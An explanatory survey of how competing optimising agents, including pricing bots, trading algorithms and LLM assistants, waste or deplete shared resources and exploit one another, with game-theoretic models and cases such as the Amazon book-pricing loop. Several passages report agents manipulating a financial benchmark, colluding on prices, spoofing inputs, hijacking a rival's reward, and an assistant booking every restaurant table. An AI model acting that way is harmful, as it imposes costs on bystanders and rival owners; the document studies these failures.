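# How optimising agents that compete for scarce resources exploit one another and cause unintended harm

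## What it means for optimising agents to compete for a scarce resource

An optimising agent is a computer program that chooses its actions to raise a score, whether it follows fixed rules, learns by trial and error or reasons in language. Examples include pricing bots, trading algorithms, network schedulers and assistants built on large language models. More and more of these agents draw on the same limited resources, such as computing time, bandwidth, money, customers or a renewable stock like fish. Their competition can exhaust the resource, use up effort in competing to capture it, or let one program profit from another's weaknesses, often without anybody having designed a program to do harm. Fishing fleets and firms caused the same problems long before software did. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation,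 argues that delegating to advanced agents could make such conflicts emerge faster and on a larger scale.

### The Amazon pricing loop of 2011

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a researcher in his biology laboratory looked on Amazon for Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 reference work then out of print. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new copies at well over a million dollars each. The prices of the new copies had risen by the next day.

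The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, let software set their prices. Once a day profnath's program fixed its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's program fixed its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

a rise of about 27%, and *n* rounds turned a starting price *p* into *p* × 1.2684ⁿ. Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011) gives bordeebook's first observed price as $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds from there lead to $23.7 million, which agrees with the peak of $23,698,655.93 that Eisen saw on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Somebody had noticed. Otherwise, as Fortune (2020) remarked, the programs could have carried on into the billions, and at 27% a round the first billion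 was only 16 rounds away.

Each rule makes sense by itself. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy in stock and wanted to offer the lowest price by the smallest possible margin. He thought bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to win an order, so it marked up the price to cover buying the book elsewhere. The price escalated because of how the two rules combined. When two sellers each set their price as a multiple of the other's, prices rise if the product of the multipliers is above 1 and fall if it is below 1.

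So harm can arise without intent, although this case caused little. Two sellers priced themselves out of a sale, and buyers could still get used copies. The case also differs from most of the others in two ways. The sellers wanted the same few customers, but this scarcity didn't drive the loop, which responded only to posted prices and would have run just as well with no customers. And nobody is known to have exploited the loop, though Eisen and the people he talked to began to think about how one might, since they could predict each price to the fifth digit.

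### Basic terms

Profnath's owner presumably wanted to sell a book at a profit. The software instead aimed for a price just below the next seller's, which was easier to measure. A *proxy metric* is a measurable score that an agent optimises in place of its owner's goal. Undercutting the next seller serves the owner's goal well enough when the book is priced at $40, but not when it is priced at $20 million.

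The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates the goal, the proxy and the discrepancy between them, and describes three cases as the proxy approaches its maximum. In the benign case, the proxy becomes less informative about the goal, but the goal still reaches its own maximum. In the weak case, the two become uncorrelated, which suggests that pushing the proxy further may no longer help. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends largely on whether extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy. If they are, optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors come to dominate, it becomes useless and then harmful. Competition makes this worse because rivals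 can push the score into ranges that no owner has ever examined, as bordeebook's program did to profnath's.

A *scarce resource* is something limited, so that one agent's use of it leaves less for the others. When one boat lands a fish, for example, the other boats can no longer catch it. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Drivers are in equilibrium when they all keep to the right, or when they all keep to the left. An equilibrium can persist even if it is bad for every agent, because no agent can do better by changing strategy alone.

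An *external cost* is harm that falls on others and so is left out of the agent's own score. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This gives the user a wide choice but harms the other diners and the restaurants. *Exploitation* means gaining by steering another agent into situations where that agent's model or rule of choice performs badly. For example, a chess program harmlessly exploits its opponent when it picks the openings the opponent handles worst.

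### Three routes to harm

Overuse happens when each agent takes the amount that best serves its own score and the total exceeds what the resource can sustain. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of fishing groups in several regions that each see only their local fish. Once their combined catch passes a threshold, the whole fish population collapses and recovers very slowly. The agents' later catches shrink, so they and their owners bear much of the loss. People who never fished but depended on the stock also lose.

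Agents can also waste effort competing for a resource even when they leave it intact. Manheim gives the example of research funding, where grant applications take scientists' time away from science and applying harder does not increase the total money available. He thinks this sometimes diverts enough time to cause a net loss. If each agent's share is proportional to its bid, doubling every bid leaves the shares unchanged. The wasted effort harms the agents' owners and anyone who would have used the work that this effort displaced.

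Exploitation moves the loss onto a particular victim. In what traders call momentum ignition, a sophisticated participant makes trades that dupe others into buying or selling, then profits from the resulting change in price. The victim's owner loses money, though part of that loss is a transfer to the exploiter. Exploitation also affects third parties when the exploited system does a job for them. Some electricity grids compute prices with an optimisation program whose criteria are publicly known, so an owner of lines or power plants can time its maintenance to make the program produce prices in the owner's favour. Enron, the American energy company, did this legally, according to Manheim, and the buyers of the electricity paid those prices.

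### Manheim's five failure modes

Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that can do well in some scenarios behaves in ways that hurt its own outcome because of what one or more other agents do. This definition covers all three routes. It applies whether or not there is malice, and even if the system as a whole does not break down. However, it counts only harm to the agent's own outcome, so an agent that scores well by harming bystanders has not failed in Manheim's sense.

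He thinks such failures are in some sense unavoidable, because any agent works with a model simpler than the world, and other agents are the hardest part of the world to model. He uses poker to illustrate how much they add to the difficulty. Two-player Texas Hold'em without betting has about 2.8 × 10¹² possible deals. A simplified version with three rounds of betting has a complexity on the order of 10¹⁸, and a good player must also work out what each bet reveals and whether the opponent meant it to mislead.

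Two of Manheim's five failure modes can occur without an opponent. In *accidental steering*, several agents together move a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, and in which that agent's metric no longer tracks its goal. The agent could not have caused this alone. The collapsing fishery is an example, and Manheim counts the Amazon loop as another. In *coordination failure*, agents clash even though their goals were potentially compatible, as when laboratories that would all benefit from one another's research exhaust themselves competing for grants. Following the political economist Elinor Ostrom, Manheim adds that coordination can limit overuse only where people anticipate or notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism, whereas nobody at either bookseller was watching the Amazon loop.

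The remaining modes involve an opponent and a victim. In *adversarial optimisation*, the opponent has a model of the victim and selects cases that the victim's own model handles badly. Momentum ignition is an example. Manheim expects that the victims will usually be simple agents, and that their opponents will have more accurate models of them.

In *input spoofing and filtering*, an agent instead manipulates the evidence that other agents rely on. A trader who posts orders only to cancel them at once feeds false data to everyone who learns from the order book. This is illegal, and it differs from momentum ignition, in which the trades are real. Filtering hides true data, for instance by moving transactions to private venues. Manheim also includes here a suggestion from readers of Eisen's blog that buyers could abuse badly built pricing bots to get discounts. For example, a buyer might list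 a copy at a very low price, wait for the bot to lower its own price in response, and then buy from the bot.

*Goal co-option* requires the least understanding of the victim. The opponent takes control of the computer the victim runs on, or of something else the victim relies on, and directly changes the victim's reward, training labels or output.

Manheim calls the list conceptually complete, but he limits it to failures of metric optimisation, and most of his examples involve either two parties or several individually benign agents. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, object that his scenarios are abstract and that he does not examine their effect on society. The objection is fair, because several of the mechanisms he classifies are supported only by toy models or by parallels from human institutions, and the classification does not indicate how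 often any of them operates or how much harm it causes.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective. *Conflict* arises where objectives differ but overlap, and covers any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. This definition is much broader than fighting and explicitly includes the depletion of a common natural resource. *Collusion* is cooperation where people wanted competition, as when sellers jointly keep prices high.

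Most competition for scarce resources is a form of conflict. This includes contests for a fixed prize, because both sides spend money on the contest and would be better off if both spent less. When the contestants share a single goal, the same waste counts as miscoordination. Exploitation is harder to classify. If it only transfers resources from victim to exploiter, there is no alternative that both would accept, so on a strict reading it is not conflict. Hammond and colleagues nevertheless count a trading agent that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark as conflict. They treat attacks by one agent on another mainly as a security problem, and security is one of seven risk factors that can contribute to any of the three failures.

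The two schemes classify the Amazon loop differently. Hammond and colleagues mention it in a footnote to their section on collusion, as an amusing and fortunately harmless example. Manheim's label suits it better, because colluding sellers raise prices to make a profit, and sellers can't profit from a price at which nobody buys.

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion call for different remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as a true failure, which shared standards and better error handling can reduce. It argues that conflict and collusion arise when agents succeed at maximising utility, so under certain conditions they will appear regardless of safety training. That conclusion follows if the agents maximise a utility of their own, but whether language-model agents do so has to be tested by experiment. Hammond and colleagues are more cautious. They expect miscoordination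 to ease as general capabilities improve, but say that conflict and collusion may get worse.

### When competition is useful

When one competitor loses, others may gain, so the loss is not necessarily a harm overall. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that Amazon sellers can set their software to stay, for example, $1 below their rivals. Two bots with that rule push the price down until one reaches its minimum price, and the customer gains what the sellers give up. Customers can pay more when sellers don't compete. Hammond and colleagues summarise a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. According to the study, adoption raised margins by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally and by 28% in markets with two stations, because the algorithms had come to collude.

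Competition between programs can also help developers correct errors. In adversarial training, developers use one program to find inputs on which another fails, then use those inputs to improve the second program. The method depends on the two programs not cooperating. This search serves as quality control because the results go to people who can fix the faults, whereas an agent that used the same weaknesses for its own gain would be exploiting the other program.

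### Kinds of evidence

Testing agents one at a time cannot determine which of these outcomes to expect. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such tests, notes that some hazards appear only when agents interact. There are several kinds of evidence about interaction, useful for different questions.

Theory can prove that waste, collapse or exploitation follows from stated assumptions, and can sometimes bound the loss, but it cannot establish whether real programs meet those assumptions. Simulations with learning agents test whether programs develop the harmful behaviour by themselves when their reward merely permits it. Experiments with language-model agents test how systems like those now deployed behave when they share a resource or face a rival, though the experimenter chooses the setting and usually simplifies it.

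Records from exchanges, blockchains and shared networks show the size of the losses where real money and traffic are at stake, but they seldom show what a program was optimising or what would have happened without it. Trials of taxes, quotas, auction rules and other limits test whether these changes reduce the damage and measure how much useful competition they remove.

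## Theory of waste and depletion when many agents share one resource

Economists built the standard models of waste and depletion for people and firms, but the models apply easily to programs because they describe an agent only by the score it maximises and the choices open to it. In equilibrium, the agents as a group often get less from the resource than they could have. How much less depends on the number of agents, how their actions affect one another and what happens to the money they spend.

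### Spending to win a fixed prize

A *contest* is a competition in which agents spend resources to win a share of a fixed prize and do not get the spending back. Firms lobbying for the same import licence are in a contest, as are trading firms buying ever faster connections to reach the same trade first. The economist Gordon Tullock started the literature on the standard model in 1967, according to *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018).

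Suppose that *n* agents compete for a prize worth *V*, and that each agent's share is its own spending divided by total spending. If one agent spends *x* and the others together spend *y*, its profit is

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

A little more spending raises the agent's winnings at a rate of *V* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² and its costs at a rate of 1. The agent does best where the two rates are equal:

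*V* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1.

Identical agents all spend the same amount in equilibrium, so *y* = (*n* − 1)*x* and *x* + *y* = *nx*. Substituting these gives *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1, and therefore

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Together, the *n* agents spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*, and each makes a profit of *V*/*n*². With a prize of 100, two agents spend 25 each and waste 50 in total. Ten agents spend only 9 each, but together they waste 90, and each makes a profit of 1.

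The agents would all gain if they all spent less, because each agent's share depends only on its proportion of the total spending. Two agents who spent 5 each would still get half the prize each, and each would make a profit of 45 instead of 25. But against a rival who spends 5, an agent does best by spending about 17, which wins 78% of the prize and raises its profit to about 60. The rival then has a reason to spend more too, and spending stops rising only when both spend 25.

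The fraction burned also depends on how sharply spending affects the shares. In a more general contest, each agent's share is proportional to its spending raised to a power τ. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives each agent's equilibrium profit as

*V* × (1/*n* − τ(*n* − 1)/*n*²)

as long as τ is below *n*/(*n* − 1), and as zero otherwise. Setting τ = 1 gives the result derived above. With τ = 0.5, two agents burn only a quarter of the prize, while with τ = 2 they burn all of it. This matters for races between programs, because a trader who arrives slightly earlier may take the whole trade, and that corresponds to a very high τ.

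The result also depends on the assumption that each unit of effort costs the same as the last, which makes the fraction of the prize wasted independent of the prize's size. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a different contest, with many contestants and many prizes, in which the cost of effort rises with the square of effort. There the fraction wasted grows in proportion to the size of the prize. For a large enough prize, the formula puts the total cost of effort above the combined value of the prizes, though contestants who were free to stay out would presumably do so before that point.

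The other assumption is that all the agents choose at the same time. Two agents spend the same whether they move in turn or at once, but with more agents the timing affects how much they spend. *Optimal Sequential Contests* shows that when agents move one after another, even a few of them spend, in total, almost as much as the prize is worth.

### Waste among agents with compatible goals

The contestants above each want the prize for themselves. Manheim also models waste among agents with compatible goals, which he calls *unintended resource contention*. Each agent splits a limited budget between bidding for a resource and using it, and the agents receive the resource in proportion to their bids. Each agent's goal depends on what all the agents together get out of the resource. Bids only move the resource from one agent to another, whereas spending on its use can benefit everybody.

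Suppose two laboratories, each with a budget of 60, bid for time on a computing cluster. If each bids 25, as in the contest for a prize of 100, each gets half the time and has 35 left for research. If each bid only 1, each would still get half the time but would have 59 left.

Manheim argues that agents with a common goal can outbid each other because neither anticipates the conflict. An agent may treat computing time as a step towards its goal and its rivals as part of the background, and it will then bid much as a selfish agent would. If each laboratory knew that the other's research served its own goal equally well, it would gain nothing from a larger share. In a variant of the model where the agents' rewards are identical, lack of coordination alone makes them overspend. Manheim adds that agents differ in ability, so a less capable agent can hurt its own goal by capturing a resource and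 using it badly.

These agents would stop wasting money if they understood one another's goals, but the selfish contestants already know everything about the contest and overspend anyway.

### Overuse of a commons

A contest leaves the prize intact. In a *commons*, a shared stock that many can draw on and that overuse can exhaust, the use itself lowers the return. Suppose that each unit harvested yields *a* − *H*, where *H* is the total harvest of all *n* agents and *a* is a constant. An agent that harvests *h* units earns

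*h* × (*a* − *H*).

If it takes one more unit, it gains about *a* − *H* from that unit but loses about 1 on each of the *h* units it already takes. It stops when the gain equals the loss, at *a* − *H* = *h*. Since all the agents reason in the same way, *H* = *nh*, and so

*h* = *a*/(*n* + 1).

The total harvest is then *na*/(*n* + 1), each unit yields *a*/(*n* + 1), and the total return is *na*²/(*n* + 1)². A single owner would harvest *a*/2 units for a return of *a*²/4, which is the most the commons can provide. Dividing the first return by the second shows that independent harvesters keep

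4*n*/(*n* + 1)²

of the best attainable return. This comes to 89% for two harvesters and 33% for ten.

With *a* = 66, for example, a single owner harvests 33 units that yield 33 each, for a return of 1,089. Two independent harvesters take 22 units each, which raises the total to 44 and lowers the yield per unit to 22 and the combined return to 968. Ten harvesters take only 6 units each, but their total of 60 lowers the yield per unit to 6 and the combined return to 360. If one of the ten then takes another unit, the return on all 60 existing units falls, but that agent bears the loss on only its own 6, and the loss on the other 54 is an external cost.

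Two harvesters therefore do little damage, whereas two contestants waste half the prize. With many agents, both models predict that nearly all the value is lost, and a hundred harvesters keep only about 4% of the best possible return. However, the calculation covers a single period in which the yield falls smoothly, so it can describe a crowded fishery where nobody earns much but not a sudden collapse.

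### Collapse past a threshold

Manheim models sudden collapse separately. Each agent controls one variable and tries to make it as large as possible. Let *S* be the sum of all the agents' variables and *T* a threshold. The agents' shared goal is worth

*b* + *S* if *S* is at most *T*, and *b* − *S* if *S* is greater than *T*,

where *b* is a constant. Up to the threshold, every increase helps. Beyond it, everything the agents have added counts against them.

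Suppose that the threshold is 100 and that ten agents have each set their variable to 9, so that the goal is worth *b* + 90. If only one agent raises its variable to 11, the sum rises to 92, which is safe, but if all ten do so, the sum reaches 110 and the value of the goal falls to *b* − 110. Every agent's own metric still improves from 9 to 11, so the loss doesn't appear in any of them.

These agents fail because they cannot see one another's variables. If they could all see the sum and knew the threshold, they could stop at exactly 100, and none of them would want to move. Better information would not help the harvesters in the previous model, who overuse the commons even though they know the yield formula. The fishing groups in Manheim's example cannot see the whole stock and are usually selfish too, which he thinks makes the dynamics more extreme.

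Manheim gives two reasons to expect surprises. People often discover such a threshold only when something breaks, and agents are likely to find it easier and more rewarding to manipulate factors that others have left alone, which can lead to accidental steering. But he assumes the threshold in his model, so the model shows only how a collapse can happen. It doesn't show which shared resources have such a threshold or how close they are to it.

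### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists measure this kind of loss by the *price of anarchy*, the ratio of the value of the best outcome a central planner could reach to the value of the worst equilibrium. In the simple contest, a planner could divide the prize with almost no spending, while the equilibrium preserves only *V*/*n* of its value. The price of anarchy is therefore *n*, which grows without limit as agents join. In other settings, it has an upper bound that holds for any number of agents.

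The best-known bound concerns traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, consider a network in which each driver or data packet takes the quickest route, given the congestion the others cause. They assume that each agent is a negligible part of the traffic. If the delay on every link is a linear function of the traffic on it, total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum.

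An example first described by Dietrich Braess reaches this bound exactly. Drivers choose between two routes, each with two links. One link of each route always takes an hour. The other takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers who use it. This variable link comes first on the upper route and second on the lower one. The drivers split evenly between the routes, so every trip takes an hour and a half.

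Now the city opens a shortcut that takes no time and leads from the middle of the upper route to the middle of the lower one, so drivers can combine the two congestible links. These links never take more than an hour, so they are never slower than the fixed links, and everybody switches to them. The trip now takes two hours. No driver can do better by going back, because each of the old routes now also takes two hours. A planner would ignore the shortcut and keep the trip at an hour and a half, so the ratio is 2 to 1.5, or 4/3.

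The agents need not be selfish for this to happen. Roughgarden and Tardos note that the same equilibrium arises when a network protocol finds the path with the least delay for each user. Slowing some links can help. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) proves that with two parallel links, well-chosen extra delays bring the ratio below 1.192, even when those delays count toward the total delay.

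The bound depends on delays being linear. Roughgarden and Tardos show that the ratio can be arbitrarily large if delays may rise in any way with traffic. Suppose one road always takes an hour and another takes *x*¹⁰⁰ hours, where *x* is the share of drivers using it. The second road is almost instantaneous until it is nearly full and never takes more than an hour, so everybody uses it and spends an hour. If a planner sent 5% of the drivers down the first road, the average trip would take a little over three minutes. Computer networks and servers often behave like the second road, with short delays until they approach capacity. A weaker guarantee holds whenever delay never falls as traffic grows. Total delay in equilibrium is then no greater than the minimum a planner could achieve with twice as much traffic.

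The bound of 4/3 for linear delays also assumes that each agent's load is negligible. When each agent carries a noticeable load that it cannot split between routes, the bound rises to 2.5, or slightly more if the loads differ in size.

### Sharing capacity in proportion to bids

A second bound concerns agents that pay for a resource. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, study users who share a communication link. Each user pays a bid to the link's manager and receives a share of the capacity equal to that bid divided by the sum of all bids. Every user values additional capacity, but values each extra unit no more than the one before.

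If the users take the price per unit as given, this scheme divides the link in the way that maximises its total value to them. A large user that understands its own effect on the price holds back, because bidding for a little more capacity also raises the price of everything it already buys. Some capacity then goes to users who value it less. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the total value is still at least 3/4 of the maximum, and that no better guarantee is possible.

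In the worst case, one user values the whole link at 1, and a very large number of small users each value it at about 1/2. A planner would give the whole link to the first user, for a total value of 1. In equilibrium, the first user buys only half the link, worth 1/2 to it, and the small users share the other half, worth 1/4 to them combined. The total value is then 3/4.

### Why bids waste less than contest spending

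Sharing a link this way loses at most 25%, while ten agents in a contest waste 90% of the prize. Yet both schemes divide something in proportion to what each agent spends, and they are the same game when the users are identical and every unit of capacity is worth the same to them. If ten users each value the whole link at 100, each bids 9 and makes a profit of 1, as ten contestants would.

The difference lies in what happens to the 90 that they spend. A bid goes to the link's manager, who can use the money for something else, so it is not a loss to society. Contest spending uses up labour and materials on lobbying or duplicate cables. The 25% bound therefore measures only the value lost when capacity goes to the wrong users, which cannot happen when all users are identical. The users themselves still lose what they bid. In the worst case above, the link provides 3/4 in value and the bids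 add up to 1/2, which leaves the users with only 1/4.

The table compares how much of the attainable value remains in each model when all the agents are identical.

| Number of agents | Contest | Commons | Bids paid to a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 89% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 56% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | 100% |

In practice, much spending is partly a transfer to someone else and partly a loss of resources. When a trading firm pays for a faster connection, the builder of the line earns some profit, but most of the price may cover cable, towers and engineers' time. Judging how wasteful a competition is therefore requires knowing who receives the money and what they give up for it, as well as how much the agents spend.

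### Known payoffs and the road to equilibrium

The contest and commons calculations assume that every agent knows how its payoff depends on what the others do. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) points out that the 25% bound also requires the users to know one another's valuations. Competing firms' programs rarely have this information.

Proportional sharing has a weaker guarantee under weaker assumptions. In *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations*, Caragiannis and Voudouris (2014) prove that it still achieves at least half of the maximum value when users are uncertain about one another's valuations. The same bound holds for *coarse correlated equilibria*, a broader class of outcomes in which no agent would have done better by sticking to one fixed action throughout. This is useful for software because no-regret learners,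 which over time do about as well as the best single fixed action, approach such outcomes when they play one another repeatedly. When users have limited budgets, the guarantee is between 36% and 50% of a benchmark that takes the budgets into account.

When the manager can supply more capacity at a cost, the maximum loss rises to about 34%, according to *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*. Other payment rules can reduce the loss below that of simple proportional bidding. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) mentions one by Sanghavi and Hajek that brings the price of anarchy for two agents below 8/7, a loss of less than 12.5%.

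The models also assume that agents reach an equilibrium, which does not always exist. Johari and Tsitsiklis describe users who each need two links in a row, the second with more capacity than the first. The second link never fills, so at least one user always has more of that link than it can use and gains by lowering its bid there. If all the bids fell to zero, nobody would get any capacity, and any user could win the whole link with a tiny bid. The bids therefore never settle. Johari and Tsitsiklis solve this by letting users request capacity for free on a link where nobody else pays, and the 25% bound then extends to whole networks.

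The theory assumes that an agent's score measures what its owner values. If the score is only a proxy, the owners' losses may be larger or smaller than the formulas indicate.

### Ostrom's reply

Ostrom (2009) argues in *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel lecture, that a commons can survive without government control or private ownership. Many readers had concluded the opposite from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that the users of a pasture open to all are trapped, and that each will add animals until the pasture is ruined. Unlike prisoners whom the police keep in separate cells, the users of a commons can often talk to one another and change the rules. Ostrom treats their ability to do so as an empirical matter that varies from case to case.

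Her group read more than 500 case studies to find those with comparable information. Of the 44 groups of inshore fishers they analysed, 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a given place and how, and 11 had no organisation. In Nepal, farmer-run irrigation systems were in better repair than government systems, produced more rice and delivered more water to the farmers at the far end. Case studies are not a random sample, so these counts cannot be used to estimate how often commons survive in general, but the cases do refute the claim that users can never save a commons by themselves.

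Ostrom at first looked for specific rules that led to success, but these varied too much from place to place. What the long-lived systems shared, and the failed ones lacked, was a set of broader conditions:

1. People know who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and those who benefit more bear more of the costs.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
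4. Monitors who are users, or who answer to the users, watch both what people take and the state of the resource.
5. Penalties start very low and increase for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several nested layers.

Ostrom cites a review by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás of over 100 studies, two-thirds of which confirmed that robust systems meet most of these conditions and failed ones do not. She also warns against optimism, since many groups have tried to organise and failed, including hundreds of oil firms that drew on the East Texas fields and never managed to cooperate.

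Ostrom accepts the pessimistic models for settings where users don't know one another and cannot communicate well enough to make agreements. Laboratory experiments with human subjects support this. In one design, eight people who could not talk would have earned the most as a group by putting 36 tokens into a commons. The theory predicted 64, and they put in even more. Face-to-face discussion raised earnings considerably, and groups that chose their own system of fines reached 90% of the optimum. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) likewise finds that the selfish equilibrium best describes total use when subjects can neither talk nor punish. *Externalities and Common Pool Licenses* states that experiments often find little overuse, but several of the experiments it cites let subjects talk, punish or both.

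Many optimising agents work in the kind of setting where Ostrom expects the models to hold. A pricing bot or trading program usually cannot identify who runs its rivals, make agreements with them or fine them. Developers could provide some of the missing tools, such as ways to identify, monitor and penalise agents. Manheim cautions that agents can exploit coordination mechanisms too, although algorithmic game theory offers some ways to design mechanisms that resist this.

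## Theory of how one optimising agent exploits another

In the contest and commons models, all the agents are alike and all of them lose, whereas exploitation has a winner and a victim. The victim may choose by a rule as simple as picking the option that looks best, or by a learning algorithm with a mathematical guarantee.

### Planting options that look better than they are

In Manheim's model of adversarial optimisation, the victim sees only a reading of each option's value, which is the true value plus random noise, and it picks the option with the highest reading. The opponent gains whatever the victim loses. Unlike the victim, the opponent knows how noisy each reading is, so it can steer the victim towards options with a low value and a lot of noise.

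Suppose the victim picks the option with the highest reading, and starts with ten options that each have a true value of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest reading averages about 0.8, so the victim overestimates what it will get, but this does no harm because all ten options are worth the same. Now the opponent adds ten options with a true value of −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 3. Many of their readings are very low, but the highest averages about 3.6. The victim now picks one of the added options about 96% of the time, so the true value it gets falls from 0 to an average of −0.96, while the average reading of its chosen option rises from 0.8 to more than 3.6.

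Every reading is correct on average, and the opponent has falsified nothing. The victim loses because choosing the option with the highest reading favours noisy options, and this effect grows with the number of options. With a hundred planted options, the highest reading would average about 6.5.

A victim that knew how noisy each reading was could defend itself by discounting the noisier ones. If it assumed that true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its best estimate would be 0.8 times the reading for an honest option and only 0.1 times the reading for a planted one. It would then choose an honest option about four times in five. Optimising less hard would help much less. A victim that picked at random among the five highest readings would still choose a planted option about 60% of the time. Manheim thinks that limits on how hard an agent optimises can stop it from exploiting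 others but do not protect it from exploitation.

In another of Manheim's models, the opponent relies on the victim's choices. The victim maximises its goal plus a quantity *X* that is worthless to the victim's owner, and the opponent maximises its own goal multiplied by *X*. In a simplified version, *X* is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Over all cases, the product is useless as a metric for the opponent, because a high product means a low goal half the time. But the victim's choices favour cases where *X* is +1, where the product equals the opponent's goal. Manheim calls this choice of metric purely parasitic, because it would not work without the victim.

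### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An opponent can also exploit a victim that measures its own results perfectly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Two fishing programs that share a stock face roughly this choice if cooperating means taking a small catch. A player gets more by defecting in any single round, but players who meet repeatedly can base their moves on earlier rounds.

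*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes strategies that let one player fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. An *extortion strategy* makes the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 a set multiple of the victim's gain. In the paper's example with a multiple of 3, the extortioner looks only at the last round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only the extortioner cooperated, 7/26 if only the victim cooperated, and 0 if both defected.

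| Last round | Extortioner's score | Victim's score | Imbalance | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 5 | 0 | +7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The imbalance is the extortioner's score minus 1, less three times the victim's score minus 1. The extortioner changes its behaviour in proportion to it. After cooperating, it lowers its chance of cooperating from 1 by 4/26 or 13/26. After defecting, it raises that chance from 0 by 7/26 or leaves it at 0. Each change is 1/26 of the imbalance. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because the rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The imbalance must therefore average zero too, which means that

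extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (victim's score − 1).

This argument doesn't depend on the victim's strategy, so the victim cannot break the relation and can only change how much the two earn in total. If the victim always defects, the extortioner soon defects for good and both get 1 a round. If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds, which gives the victim about 1.91 a round and the extortioner about 3.73. A victim that adapts to raise its own score therefore tends towards full cooperation, which raises the extortioner's score by more than its own. Together they then earn 5.64 a round, against 6 if both cooperated, so extortion lowers the total slightly and mostly transfers income from the victim to the extortioner.

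Press and Dyson prove the relation between the scores. Their simulations suggest, but do not prove, that an adapting victim always ends up cooperating fully. In runs with a multiple of 5, a victim that took small steps to improve its score always reached the point where the extortioner gets 3.94 and the victim 1.59. Remembering more rounds doesn't help the victim, and neither does changing strategy quickly. However, the extortioner can't usefully demand too large a multiple, because as the multiple grows, the victim's best score approaches 1 and it no longer has a reason to cooperate.

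A victim that understands what is happening can refuse to cooperate. Refusing hurts both players, and it makes sense only if the extortioner might respond by demanding less. If the extortioner is a fixed program that its owner has left running, the victim simply loses 0.91 a round by refusing.

### Why extortion does badly in populations

Extortioners do badly against each other because they never cooperate after both have defected, so two of them end up with a payoff of 1 each, as Adami and Hintze (2012) point out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. If successful strategies spread by copying, extortioners meet each other more and more often and lose their advantage.

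Adami and Hintze also studied a related strategy that holds every opponent's score at 2. It beats Pavlov, a strategy that repeats a move that scored well and otherwise switches, by about 2.45 to 2. But two Pavlov players earn 3 each when they meet, and in the model population Pavlov drove its rival to extinction from every starting mix. Players that recognise their own kind can avoid this by cooperating with one another and exploiting everybody else. Adami and Hintze expect this to work only until opponents evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

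In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) simulated populations of 100 players that started with extortion strategies. The populations moved to generous strategies, which reward cooperation, punish defection only mildly and tend to score lower than an opponent that defects. Extortion succeeds only in very small populations.

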